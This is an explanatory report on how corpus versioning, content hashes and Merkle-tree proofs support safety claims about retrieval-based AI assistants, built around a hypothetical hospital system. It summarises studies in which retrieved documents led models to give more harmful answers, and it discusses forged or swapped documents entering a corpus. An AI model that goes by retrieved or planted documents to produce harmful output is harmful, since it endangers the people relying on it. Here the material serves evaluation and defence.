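# Corpus versioning, snapshot pinning and document provenance as evidence for AI safety claims

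## Retrieval systems, safety claims and the evidence behind them

Some AI systems search a collection of documents, called a corpus or knowledge base, when somebody asks a question. Corpus versioning, snapshot pinning and document provenance are ways of keeping records about those documents. Versioning preserves the successive states of the corpus as people change it. Pinning makes a test or a live service use one named state, a snapshot, instead of the latest one. Provenance is the record of where a document came from, who issued it and what happened to it afterwards.

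These records matter for AI safety because a system's answers can change after a developer has tested it, judged it acceptably safe and put it into service. The model stays the same, but staff keep adding, correcting and withdrawing the documents the system draws on. Whether a test from March is still evidence of safety in June depends partly on what someone recorded about the documents in March.

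### How a question becomes an answer

Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that knowledge stored this way can be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and that it does not include a client's files or yesterday's news. Further training on new text requires access to the weights, which the vendors of many models do not give, and can damage the model's existing abilities. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not change the weights. Software searches a corpus for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model then answers using both the question and the passages.

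In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an assistant to answer medication questions. Its corpus holds 50,000 documents (such as drug monographs, dosing guidelines and local protocols) averaging 100 KB each, about 5 GB in total. A nurse asks how to adjust a gentamicin dose for a patient with poor kidney function.

Most of the work in a retrieval system happens before a user types a question. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the procedure into an offline phase, which prepares the corpus, and an online phase, which handles each question. The offline phase starts with parsing, in which software extracts the text from PDFs, web pages and word-processor files. A good loader also keeps the source address, page number, section title and timestamp, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing beside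 the text for filtering and citation.

The software then cuts each document into chunks, the passages the system will later search and fetch. The hospital's documents yield one million chunks, an average of twenty per document. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length, with some overlap between neighbouring chunks. It is fast, but Tang and colleagues note that it can end a chunk in the middle of a thought. In a dosing guideline, a badly placed cut can separate a dose from the condition attached to it.

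Next, a separate embedding model converts each chunk into a list of d numbers, called its embedding, which represents a point in d-dimensional space. The model's training places texts of similar meaning close together, so a passage headed "renal impairment" should land near a question about "poor kidney function", although the phrases share no words. The embeddings go into an index, a data structure that finds a point's near neighbours quickly.

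When the nurse's question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a point in the same space, and the index returns the k nearest chunks, where k is a small number the developer chooses. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and reaches 1 when they point the same way. The software pastes the chunks and the question into the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

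So the model works from a handful of passages out of a million. Kim and colleagues argue that if the right passage is missing, the model cannot compensate, however capable it is. That holds where the corpus is the only source of the information, as with a hospital's own protocols. They acknowledge that the model can often answer general-knowledge questions from its training. A failed search may then go unnoticed.

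In a fixed retrieval pipeline, the designer decides when a search happens. In newer systems called agents, the model chooses its own next steps during the run, including whether to search, what to search for and how often. Two runs over an identical corpus may therefore bring different passages into the prompt.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

Lewis and colleagues, who introduced the term RAG, tested how a model's answers depend on its index in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy. They listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates and asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders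 correctly with the 2018 index. With the indexes swapped, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

*Atlas* (2022) reported much the same result for a later retrieval model. The model was trained on questions with 2017 answers. Replacing its 2017 Wikipedia index with one from 2020 raised its accuracy on the 2020 answers from 1.5% to 53.1% without retraining.

Both papers present the swap as an advantage, and it is one for keeping a system up to date. It is also a warning to anyone relying on an old test, because the system that was mostly right and the one that was nearly always wrong had the same weights. Both teams picked questions whose answers had changed, so the figures show how closely answers can follow the corpus, but they don't measure how often an ordinary day's editing alters an answer.

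Developers of medical AI have found the same dependence. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* covers the pilot of a UK scheme in which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works through regulatory problems with makers of AI medical devices. One product, SmartGuideline, answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. Its prototype could search only the guidelines of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, but many test questions were about prescribing and side effects. Performance improved significantly after the developers added some drug data from the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines.

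The prototype failed to answer 35 of 413 questions for which it should have had an answer (8.5%), and the next version failed on 5 of 436 (1.1%). The new documents may not account for the whole improvement, because the prototype had also been poor at rephrasing questions, and the published totals do not separate the two causes. Separating them would require a record of which documents and software each test run used.

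Search results can also change while the documents stay byte-for-byte identical. OncoFlow, another product in the pilot, matches cancer patients to treatment guidelines, and its developers found that the choice of embedding model and chunking method strongly affected what the search retrieved. A new PDF parser may lose the column headings of a dosing table. A different chunk length moves the boundaries between passages, a new embedding model changes which texts count as similar, and a smaller k (the number of passages retrieved) drops the lowest-ranked results.

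### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written them, and AI developers have begun to borrow the form. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three parts:

- A **claim** is a statement about the system that is either true or false. For the hospital assistant it might be that the dosing advice agrees with the hospital's current guidance in at least a stated share of cases.
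- **Evidence** is something that establishes facts, such as a set of test results.
- The **argument** is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

The hospital's evidence is a safety test that the assistant passed on 1 March. The test supports the claim only if its questions resemble what nurses and doctors really ask, the graders could recognise a dangerous answer, and the system in service is the one the testers examined. The last premise is easy to leave unstated because it seems too obvious to mention on the day of the test.

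A test result describes how a particular combination of model, documents, index and settings answered certain questions on a certain date. Applying that result to any other date requires assuming that nothing relevant has changed or that the changes do not matter.

Traditional engineers could often take this premise for granted. Lee and colleagues give the example of aircraft software, which is frozen after certification. AI systems keep changing through retraining, refreshed data and new tools, and sometimes through updates to a supplier's model that the system's owner neither controls nor hears about. Lee and colleagues write that such changes "invalidate static evidence", which is slightly too strong for a change in the corpus. Correcting a typing error in a protocol does not make the assistant dangerous or the March results false. But the hospital can no longer assume that those results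 carry over. To justify relying on them again, it can repeat the test or show that the change could not have affected the answers, and either way it first needs to know what changed.

British regulators face a broader form of the problem. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) acknowledges that many concepts in device regulation, including change management, were developed for static, deterministic products. Developers in the programme reported that shifts in a supplier's model are difficult to map to discrete change events. A frequently updated corpus poses the opposite difficulty because it produces hundreds of discrete events a day, nearly all of them trivial.

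Health software in England also falls under DCB0129, a standard that requires manufacturers to manage clinical risk, maintain safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The current version dates from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists AI's unfamiliar risks and small, frequent software updates among the reasons for revising it.

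### An auditor in June

In the hospital example, the assistant passed its test on 1 March, and in June an auditor asks whether the result still applies. About 1% of the corpus's 50,000 documents change each day, which is 500 documents or, at twenty chunks each, about 10,000 chunks. By 1 June, 92 days after the test, there have been about 46,000 document changes.

The number of documents that differ from their March versions could be anywhere from 500 to 46,000, depending on how often staff revised the same ones. If they revised the same 500 every day, 49,500 are unchanged. If the changes fell at random, each document had a chance of 0.99 to the power of 92, or about 40%, of staying unchanged, which leaves around 20,000. If no document changed twice, only 4,000 are unchanged. The daily rate is the same in all three cases, so the hospital cannot tell which one applies without a record of the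 March corpus.

An exact count would still not show how much of the corpus the test covered. Kim and colleagues propose measuring this with chunk coverage, the number of different chunks that a set of test questions retrieves divided by the number of chunks in the corpus. If every question in a test retrieves the same three chunks out of a hundred, coverage is 3%, however good the answers are. If the hospital's testers asked 1,000 questions and the system retrieved five chunks for each, the test would cover at most 5,000 of the million chunks, or 0.5%.

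Most of the edits since March fell on passages that played no part in the test. Such an edit can change the test answers only if the new wording lifts the chunk into the top five for one of the questions. However, the test provided little evidence about those passages in the first place. Kim and colleagues point out that full coverage is not the goal, because a corpus contains boilerplate that nobody needs to test. But on clinical and financial documents, they found distinct retrieval faults earlier when they chose questions to reach untouched chunks than when they chose questions at random.

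Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, describe a similar hypothetical case. A purchasing agent approves a vendor under a risk policy from the company's knowledge base. Six months later, an auditor discovers that the company had already replaced that policy. The old version had stayed in the index beside the new one, and nobody can establish which of the two the agent used. *ContextNest* lists what an auditor cannot learn from many retrieval pipelines, including which version of a source informed an answer, who approved it, and whether anyone has modified it since.

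*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers to log queries together with the retrieved documents and their versions. With such a log, the hospital could show which passages the system retrieved for the nurse's gentamicin answer, but not what the March test questions would retrieve today, which is closer to what the hospital's auditor wants to know.

"Does the result still apply?" is in fact at least four questions, and they call for different records:

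- **Are these the same documents?** The auditor is asking whether the files in June match the files of 1 March, which somebody can check with content hashes, short values computed from a file's bytes that in practice differ whenever the bytes do.
- **Does search return the same passages?** Here the parser, the chunks, the embedding model and the index matter as well, since each can alter the results while every document stays the same.
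- **Did the documents come from their stated issuers?** A forged dosing guideline that entered the corpus in February would match its March copy perfectly.
- **Is the live service using them?** The hospital may hold a flawless copy of the March corpus in an archive while the nurse's question goes to a different one.

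## What a safety claim says about the documents it was tested with

The hospital's claim about its dosing advice does not mention a corpus, although the evidence for it comes from a test against one particular corpus. The omission would be harmless if results barely depended on the documents. The Wikipedia index swaps showed that results depended strongly on them, but only for questions whose answers had changed. Later studies tested ordinary factual questions and harmful requests.

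### How much a result depends on the corpus

In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) kept the language model, prompt and search settings fixed and enlarged the corpus. Their documents came in seven parts from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. The system could search one part in one state and all seven in the other, and it fetched the eight top-ranked documents in both. The main test used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries.

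A language model may answer the same question differently on two runs, so a changed answer does not prove that the corpus changed it. Ning and Li therefore asked every question twice in each state. A language model then judged whether pairs of answers gave the same fact, without knowing which state they came from. The measure of interest is a subtraction:

excess churn = disagreement between the two states − disagreement within one state

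Answers from different corpus states disagreed in 21.1% of pairs, and answers from the same state disagreed in 10.9%. The difference is 10.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.2 to 13.4. Attributing all of the 21.1% to the change in corpus would have overstated its effect by a factor of about two.

Nearly all of the excess came from 40 questions on which the system gave one answer both times with the small corpus and a different answer both times with the large one. Asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it twice named the Devastator and then twice the Executor. Most of these changes don't show up in average accuracy, which fell by only 1.5 points because 46 of 800 paired comparisons went from a correct match to a miss and 34 went the other way. On 200 questions from a second benchmark, TriviaQA, excess churn was smaller, at 2.1 points, and accuracy rose slightly.

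The 10% figure doesn't estimate what would happen in a normal week at the hospital, because a sevenfold expansion is far larger than a day's edits. The two states shared, on average, only 1.2 of their eight retrieved documents. A changed answer can also be a better one. Asked who plays Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty*, the system replied "unknown" with the small corpus and named the right actor with the large one. The same method would work for any two snapshots. The hospital could run its test questions twice on the March corpus and twice on the June corpus and see how much disagreement remains after the subtraction.

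In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, each with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models were markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and 9.2% with the paragraphs. Harmful material in Wikipedia explains only part of the rise. Two AI judges found no answer to the harmful question in 94.7% of the retrieved sets, and with those sets alone, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. In one case, a model turned a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit.

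In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves instead of retrieving them with a search engine. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions in four conditions and counted how often each model gave the correct, and therefore dangerous, answer.

| Model | No documents | One document contains the answer | On topic, without the answer | Random harmless documents |
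|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These results partly contradict An and colleagues. When AI judges rated the models' responses, on-topic documents without the answer clearly increased harmfulness only in Qwen, with a slight increase in Phi. The papers may disagree partly because they define a safe document differently. An and colleagues used AI judges to label their documents, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the document known to contain the answer.

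Most of the models in both studies are small, and none had the input and output filters of a commercial product. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two proprietary models that An and colleagues tried, hardly changed. So the percentages will not transfer to the hospital's assistant. Both studies still indicate that a safety test of a model without a corpus is poor evidence about the same model with one, and the table shows that a single extra document among those retrieved can matter a great deal.

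### Input manifests

Safety engineers met this problem before language models did, because a test of an old design may not apply to a new one. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed attaching an input manifest to every item of evidence. The manifest is a list of whatever the evidence came from:

m = {(a₁, v₁), ..., (aₙ, vₙ)}

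Each aᵢ is an artefact, such as a design document, and vᵢ is the version the engineers used. When somebody issues version v of artefact a, software searches the manifests for an entry with a = aᵢ and v > vᵢ. If it finds one, the evidence is based on an old input.

Their example is a system that estimates fuel levels in heavy road vehicles, where an empty tank also cuts the power to the steering and brakes. The system's software has five threads, tasks that take turns on one processor. The engineers had used a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, to establish that the threads never block one another or run forever without making progress. Suppose an engineer later removes the fuel-estimation thread, moves its work into the fuel-warning thread and issues the design as version 1.1. The manifest for the model-checking result lists an earlier version, so the software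 that checks manifests flags the result as suspect and somebody knows to run the analysis again. If the inputs also have manifests, this software can trace a result further back, for instance from a fault analysis to the component tests behind its failure rates.

The hospital's manifest for the 1 March test would list all 50,000 documents, with entries such as (gentamicin monograph, 7) and (renal dosing protocol, 3), followed by the parser, the chunk length, the embedding model, the language model and the prompt. On 2 March, 500 documents have new versions, so the software flags the test. It flags the test again on 3 March, and staff soon learn to ignore the daily warnings.

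The check also misses some changes. A dosing alert that the hospital adds on 2 March has no entry in the manifest, yet it could push a tested passage out of the search results. The check also misses documents that are withdrawn or restored to an older state, because they have no later version. The hospital can catch these changes by entering the corpus as a single artefact with its own version and checking for any difference from the tested version, rather than only a higher version number. A list of documents under that entry would then show which ones changed.

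Jaradat and colleagues had neither implemented their checks nor studied whether they would be worthwhile. They also did not claim to have invented version tracking, which the programming tool *make* has long used to decide what to rebuild. Engineers have since built similar tools. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) applies one to a self-parking car. The tool identifies evidence by its hash and stores the safety argument as a program in which each claim follows from smaller ones. If the requirements change, it re-runs four claims immediately and reconsiders five others only if their own inputs have changed. With such a tool, the hospital would not need to repeat its safety test after a parser upgrade if the new parser extracted exactly the same text. The team wrote the argument's rules by hand and demonstrated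 a connection to only one testing tool, so the case study shows that the mechanism runs but not how well it would handle a full safety case.

Newer proposals compare hashes instead of version numbers. In *Assay* (2026), which concerns software written with AI help, a claim is stale whenever the hashes of the code it covers differ from the recorded ones. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) also requires the evidence to be signed by an authorised party and to be no older than a maximum age.

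Requiring the corpus to match the tested version exactly would bring back the daily alarm. One answer is to grade the response to each change. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes a procedure that marks parts of a safety case for revision, rechecking or reuse. *R-BED* (2026) lists retrieval sources among the components that evidence may depend on. It records how critical each dependency is to each item of evidence. That rating and the size of a change help determine whether the change has no effect, needs human review or needs a new test. This approach suits a corpus better, but someone at the hospital must decide beforehand which documents are critical.

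Practice lags behind these designs. *ACCESS* (2024) cites a finding that engineers assess the effect of changes on safety cases mostly by hand. The Eclipse Foundation's *Managing Statements for safety-related Software* tells contributors to mark a statement "Suspect" when an artefact behind it changes. Thursfield, an engineer at the software company Codethink, reported that the accompanying tool can catch real problems, such as the accidental deletion of a needed copy of a software source, but that it flagged the deletion only when somebody happened to run it for another purpose.

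### From the March test to the June service

A manifest supplies part of an argument. Written out in full, the hospital's case for relying on its March result in June runs as follows:

1. The record identifies everything that the test could search.
2. The test ran against the collection in the record.
3. The result supports the claim for that collection and that use.
4. The live service uses the same collection.
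5. So the claim holds for the live service.

A complete record of the files may not match what the system searched. The index may still hold an old policy, as in the purchasing agent's case. An agent may also have access to a second database or the live web. The record therefore has to cover the index and every other source the system can access.

One objection to the second premise is that nothing in a manifest ties it to a test run. Somebody could attach the 1 March manifest to a result from February, or run the test five times and file only the best score. *Assay* partly addresses this by recording what the tool observed, including the command, its exit code and a hash of the full output, and by keeping failed runs. The hospital's test software could likewise read the snapshot's identifier when it starts and write it into the results. An auditor would still have to trust whoever controls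 that software.

The step from the test result to the safety claim is the hardest to defend, and better records of the corpus do little to support it. Suppose all 1,000 test answers were acceptable. If the questions were a random sample of what nurses and doctors ask, the true rate of dangerous answers is probably below 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 acceptable answers in a row would occur only about 5% of the time. But test questions are seldom a random sample, and these would have reached only a tiny part of the corpus. Graders also make mistakes. In Ning and Li's main test, about one pair of answers in nine disagreed even when nothing had changed.

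The fourth premise needs evidence from the live service because the software may, for example, fall back on an older index after a fault.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the model, the prompt, the search settings, the users and the outside world be the same in every way that matters. Suppose the hospital freezes its corpus on 1 March and a regulator lowers a maximum dose in May. In June the documents still match perfectly, but the claim is now false because the assistant's advice, based on the frozen corpus, no longer agrees with current guidance. A maximum age for evidence, as in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, gives some protection because it forces a new test even when every hash matches.

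A mismatch between the March and June corpora makes the evidence for the claim suspect. This calls for an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the claim is false. What the hospital should do in the meantime depends on the possible harm. It might carry on after a change to the canteen's opening hours, but suspend dosing answers after a change to the gentamicin protocol.

### Four forms of claim

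The hospital can also avoid the daily mismatch by changing its claim. A claim can concern one snapshot, any corpus close to that snapshot, the process that admits documents, or the assistant's behaviour regardless of what it retrieves.

| What the claim is about | Example | Records it needs | When it stops covering the live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One snapshot | With the 1 March corpus, at least 99% of dosing answers agree with guidance | Hashes of the documents and index, system settings, test log | At the first edit |
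| Any corpus within a stated distance | The same holds while at most 5% of documents differ from 1 March | The same, plus a comparison with the live corpus and tests at several distances | When the difference passes the limit |
| The admission process | The same holds for any corpus whose documents all passed the pharmacists' review | Source and approval of each document, versions of the review rules, tests of several resulting corpora | When the process changes or somebody bypasses it |
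| Behaviour whatever is retrieved | The assistant never displays a gentamicin dose above a fixed limit | Versions of the model and safeguards, tests with misleading documents | When the model or the safeguards change |

A claim about one snapshot is the easiest to support, but it stops being useful the soonest. It remains true of the past, but it applies to the hospital's live service for less than a day unless the hospital keeps the service on the March snapshot and accepts that its advice will become outdated.

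A claim lasts longer if it allows some distance from the March corpus, measured as the number of documents that staff have added, removed or changed, divided by the number in the March corpus. If 1% of documents change each day at random, the share that differs after n days is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so a claim with a 5% limit lasts five days and one with a 10% limit lasts ten. If staff keep revising the same 500 documents, the share never exceeds 1% and the claim never lapses under either limit.

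That second case shows why counting documents is a weak measure, because those 500 might include every dosing protocol. Conversely, most of Ning and Li's answers kept their meaning even though the search results had changed almost completely. A better distance for the hospital would be the share of test questions that now retrieve different passages. The hospital can measure this by rerunning the searches, without generating or grading any answers. If a question retrieves the same passages in the same order, a fixed model receives the same prompt as in March, and only ordinary run-to-run variation remains. This measure doesn't cover questions outside the test, so the hospital might also decide that any edit to a high-risk drug's documents puts the corpus outside the limit.

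A claim about the process for admitting documents can remain valid through thousands of edits. It depends on sound documents making a sound corpus, and the evidence for that is mixed. An and colleagues found that a safe model with safe documents can still produce unsafe answers. Two documents that are each correct can also mislead together, for example when an adult protocol and a children's protocol both appear in the results. So the hospital would have to test some of the corpora that its process produces. A process that produces a failing corpus one time in five would still pass twelve monthly tests in a row about 7% of the time. Successive months also share most of their documents, so the twelve tests are weaker evidence than twelve independent ones.

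The broadest claim is that the assistant behaves safely whatever it retrieves, and it needs no record of the corpus. It is also the hardest to establish by testing, because nobody can try every possible set of documents, and all five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* gave dangerous answers far more often when a document supplied them. The claim is more manageable when ordinary software enforces it. For example, a program could block any gentamicin dose above a fixed limit, regardless of what the model writes. But this check guarantees much less than the original claim, since a dose below the limit can still be wrong for a patient with poor kidney function. The table of limits is also a document, so somebody has to track its versions.

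Each form is therefore somewhat less exact but holds for longer, and it needs wider testing to justify its broader scope. The hospital could combine them by enforcing dose limits at all times, relying on the pharmacists' review from day to day, and running the full test on a new snapshot every month.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main documentation duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its most direct requirement about a searched collection covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Under paragraph 3(b) of the European Commission's *Article 12*, logs must record the reference database against which the system checked its input. The paragraph doesn't mention versions, so a provider could argue that the database's name is enough. With only a name, an investigator could not tell whether a particular person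 was on the list at the time of the search. Other high-risk systems have a more general duty to log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications.

Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, technical documentation includes the system's version, the provenance of its training data, the main characteristics of its test data, relevant changes over the system's life, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. No item mentions a corpus that the system searches when it answers. A provider could reasonably describe one under the system's architecture, but the Annex does not explicitly require the provider to identify the exact corpus used in a test.

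The Annex does allow a claim about process, because it calls for a description of "pre-determined changes" to the system and its performance. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition of a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. Routine corpus updates that the provider planned and documented seem to fall outside that definition.

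None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex), postponed them but did not change the wording of Article 12 or Annex IV. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

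The Omnibus also lets smaller firms provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form. For some regulated products, the Commission may limit the record-keeping and documentation requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The rules apply to systems on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing documents would probably not count as a design change, so an older assistant's corpus could be replaced many times before the rules applied to it.

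## Identifying a document collection by content hashes

The hospital's manifest for its 1 March test identified documents by version number, with entries such as (renal dosing protocol, 3). If someone corrects a dose without raising the version number, any check that compares version numbers will still pass. Comparing file sizes can also miss a change, since replacing "5 mg" with "7 mg" leaves the size the same. *SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for comparing methods of machine-checked software development, pins most of its inputs by hash. For one comparison, however, it relies on matching byte sizes as evidence that two stages ran the same client program, and the paper reports this as a gap.

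Software computes a content hash from the file's bytes, so nobody has to remember to update it.

### Hash functions

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same value. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although only one letter differs. Comparing two files' hashes therefore shows whether the files match, but not how much they differ.

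Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes. Corpus records rely on nobody being able to find such files. An attacker who wants to replace the gentamicin monograph with a different file that has the same SHA-256 hash would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The chance that any two of the hospital's million chunks share a hash by accident is also negligible, at about 4 in 10⁶⁶.

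A dishonest supplier of documents has more freedom, because it can write both files. It could prepare a safe guideline and a dangerous one with the same hash, let the hospital test the safe one and swap them later. Finding such a pair, called a collision, takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts with SHA-256, which is still far beyond available computing power. Researchers found a collision for SHA-1, an older function, in 2017, so SHA-1 is a poor choice for a corpus that accepts documents from outside.

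Attacks on SHA-256 have so far worked in practice only on weakened versions. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) shows how to find a message with a given hash when the function stops after 19 or 20 of its 64 steps. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely from hash functions and can use SHA-256, so the announcement gives no particular reason to distrust SHA-256. The hospital should still write the function's name beside every hash. If SHA-256 ever looks doubtful, staff can rehash the documents with a newer function, provided they still have them.

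### From single documents to a corpus identifier

To identify the whole corpus, the hospital first hashes each document and lists the names and hashes in a manifest. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for AI agents that work on genome writing, publishes a manifest of its analysis files. A script recomputes every hash in the manifest each time a programmer commits a change.

By comparing its March and June manifests, the hospital can tell its auditor exactly how many documents changed. It can also hash the manifest itself. The resulting 32 bytes identify all 50,000 documents, because a change to any document changes its entry in the manifest and therefore the manifest's hash. *SaltBench* uses one hash in this way for a set of 207 items, and its software does not run a stage whose inputs do not match the recorded hashes.

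A hash of the manifest is awkward for checking one document. If the auditor kept only the 32-byte hash and wants to confirm that a particular dosing protocol was in the March corpus, the hospital has to send the complete manifest, with 1.6 MB of hashes and the name of every other document. A manifest of the million chunks would contain 32 MB of hashes.

A Merkle tree greatly reduces the data needed for this check. Software hashes each document, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the Merkle root, is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such a tree for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

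The example corpus has four documents: a gentamicin monograph (A), a renal dosing protocol (B), a paracetamol guideline (C) and a sepsis protocol (D). H stands for SHA-256, ‖ means "followed by", and 0 and 1 are single bytes placed at the front of the input to H.

| Hash | How to compute it | After an edit to C |
|---|---|---|
| a | H(0 ‖ A) | Same |
| b | H(0 ‖ B) | Same |
| c | H(0 ‖ C) | New |
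| d | H(0 ‖ D) | Same |
| p | H(1 ‖ a ‖ b) | Same |
| q | H(1 ‖ c ‖ d) | New |
| Root r | H(1 ‖ p ‖ q) | New |

The edit changes three of the seven hashes, all on the path from C to the root.

Suppose the auditor has the root r from March and wants to know whether B was in the corpus. The hospital sends B, its position in the tree and two hashes, a and q. The auditor computes b from B, p from a and b, and a root from p and q. If that root equals r, B was in the corpus. This is a membership proof, and the auditor never sees A, C or D. To pass off a forged protocol as B, the hospital would have to find different inputs that produce one of the same hashes, which is infeasible.

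The 0 and 1 prevent a subtler forgery. Without them, p would be the hash of 64 bytes, a followed by b, so someone could present those 64 bytes as a document. The proof would succeed even though the corpus never contained that document.

An odd number of items can also give two different collections the same root. The algorithm that Sun and Evans (2026) give in *Composable Attestation* pairs a leftover hash with itself, so the list A, B, C has the same root as A, B, C, C. The difference matters in a search corpus because a duplicated chunk can take up two of the five places in the prompt. Laurie and colleagues instead move the leftover hash up a level unpaired. With three documents, their root is H(1 ‖ p ‖ c), and adding a second copy of C changes it.

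Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of items it can hold. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ (1,048,576) items, enough for the hospital's million chunks, so a membership proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the assistant's log lists the five passages it used for the nurse's gentamicin answer, five proofs totalling about 3 KB can show that all five were in the March corpus.

Proving that a document was absent takes more preparation. If the hospital learns in June that a forged guideline is in circulation, it may want to show that the March corpus did not contain it. If software sorted the document hashes before building the tree, the hospital can show the two neighbouring hashes that the forgery's hash would fall between. Sun and Evans suggest sorting for a different purpose, to make the root independent of the documents' order. The auditor has to trust that the hashes were sorted,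 or check this once against the full list. The proof covers only one exact file, since a copy of the forgery with an extra space has a different hash.

Sun and Evans also describe cryptographic accumulators, an alternative whose proofs stay the same size however large the collection grows. Some depend on less familiar mathematical assumptions and take more work to update. The hospital's Merkle tree proofs are only 640 bytes, so it has little to gain from switching.

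A root carries no date, so somebody at the hospital could compute one in June from whatever files were at hand and label it 1 March. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026) describes its list of file hashes as "an integrity check, not a trusted timestamp or third-party attestation". Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, hashed their experimental design before running it but lodged no copy with an outside registry, so they call their hypotheses "pre-declared" rather than the stronger "pre-registered". The hospital can easily establish the date by sending the root to its auditor on the day of the test. Signed timestamps serve the same purpose.

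### What counts as the same document

A hash comparison shows whether any bytes differ, but the auditor wants to know whether a difference could change an answer. The hospital therefore has to choose which bytes to hash.

Researchers can identify a document collection by hashing the original files, the text that the parser extracts from them, or the chunks. Hashes of the original files show whether a source has changed. Hashes of the extracted text also change when a new parser reads the same file differently. Chunk hashes identify the passages that a search can return, and nearly all of them change when the chunk length changes. Keeping more than one kind of hash can show at which stage a change occurred. *ScienceCUA* (2026), which tests agents that operate scientific software, freezes a separate corpus of documentation for each of six applications. For every web page, it saves the requested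 and final addresses, the download time and a hash of the raw HTML, and it freezes the normalised text.

Levy and colleagues hash the corpus fingerprint together with the embedding model, the number of dimensions and the chunking settings. Their software rebuilds the index whenever this hash changes. They don't list the parser as an input, so the hospital would need to add the parser's version or hash the text it extracts.

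Files with the same content often differ in their raw bytes. They may use different line endings or encode the same accented letter differently. In *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing* (2026), for example, rerunning the data analysis script on the same inputs reproduces every number, but different metadata in the output file changes its hash. The usual remedy is to convert files to a canonical form, a fixed way of writing the content that removes such differences, before hashing them.

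A canonical form can also remove too much. NFKC, a standard way of normalising Unicode text, turns superscripts into ordinary digits. A threshold of 50 × 10⁹ platelets per litre becomes 50 × 109, so a guideline that contains this error has the same hash as the correct one. Converting everything to lower case merges Mg (magnesium) with mg (milligrams). A safe rule is to remove only differences that never reach the search software or the model, and the simplest way to follow it is to hash the text exactly as it enters the index.

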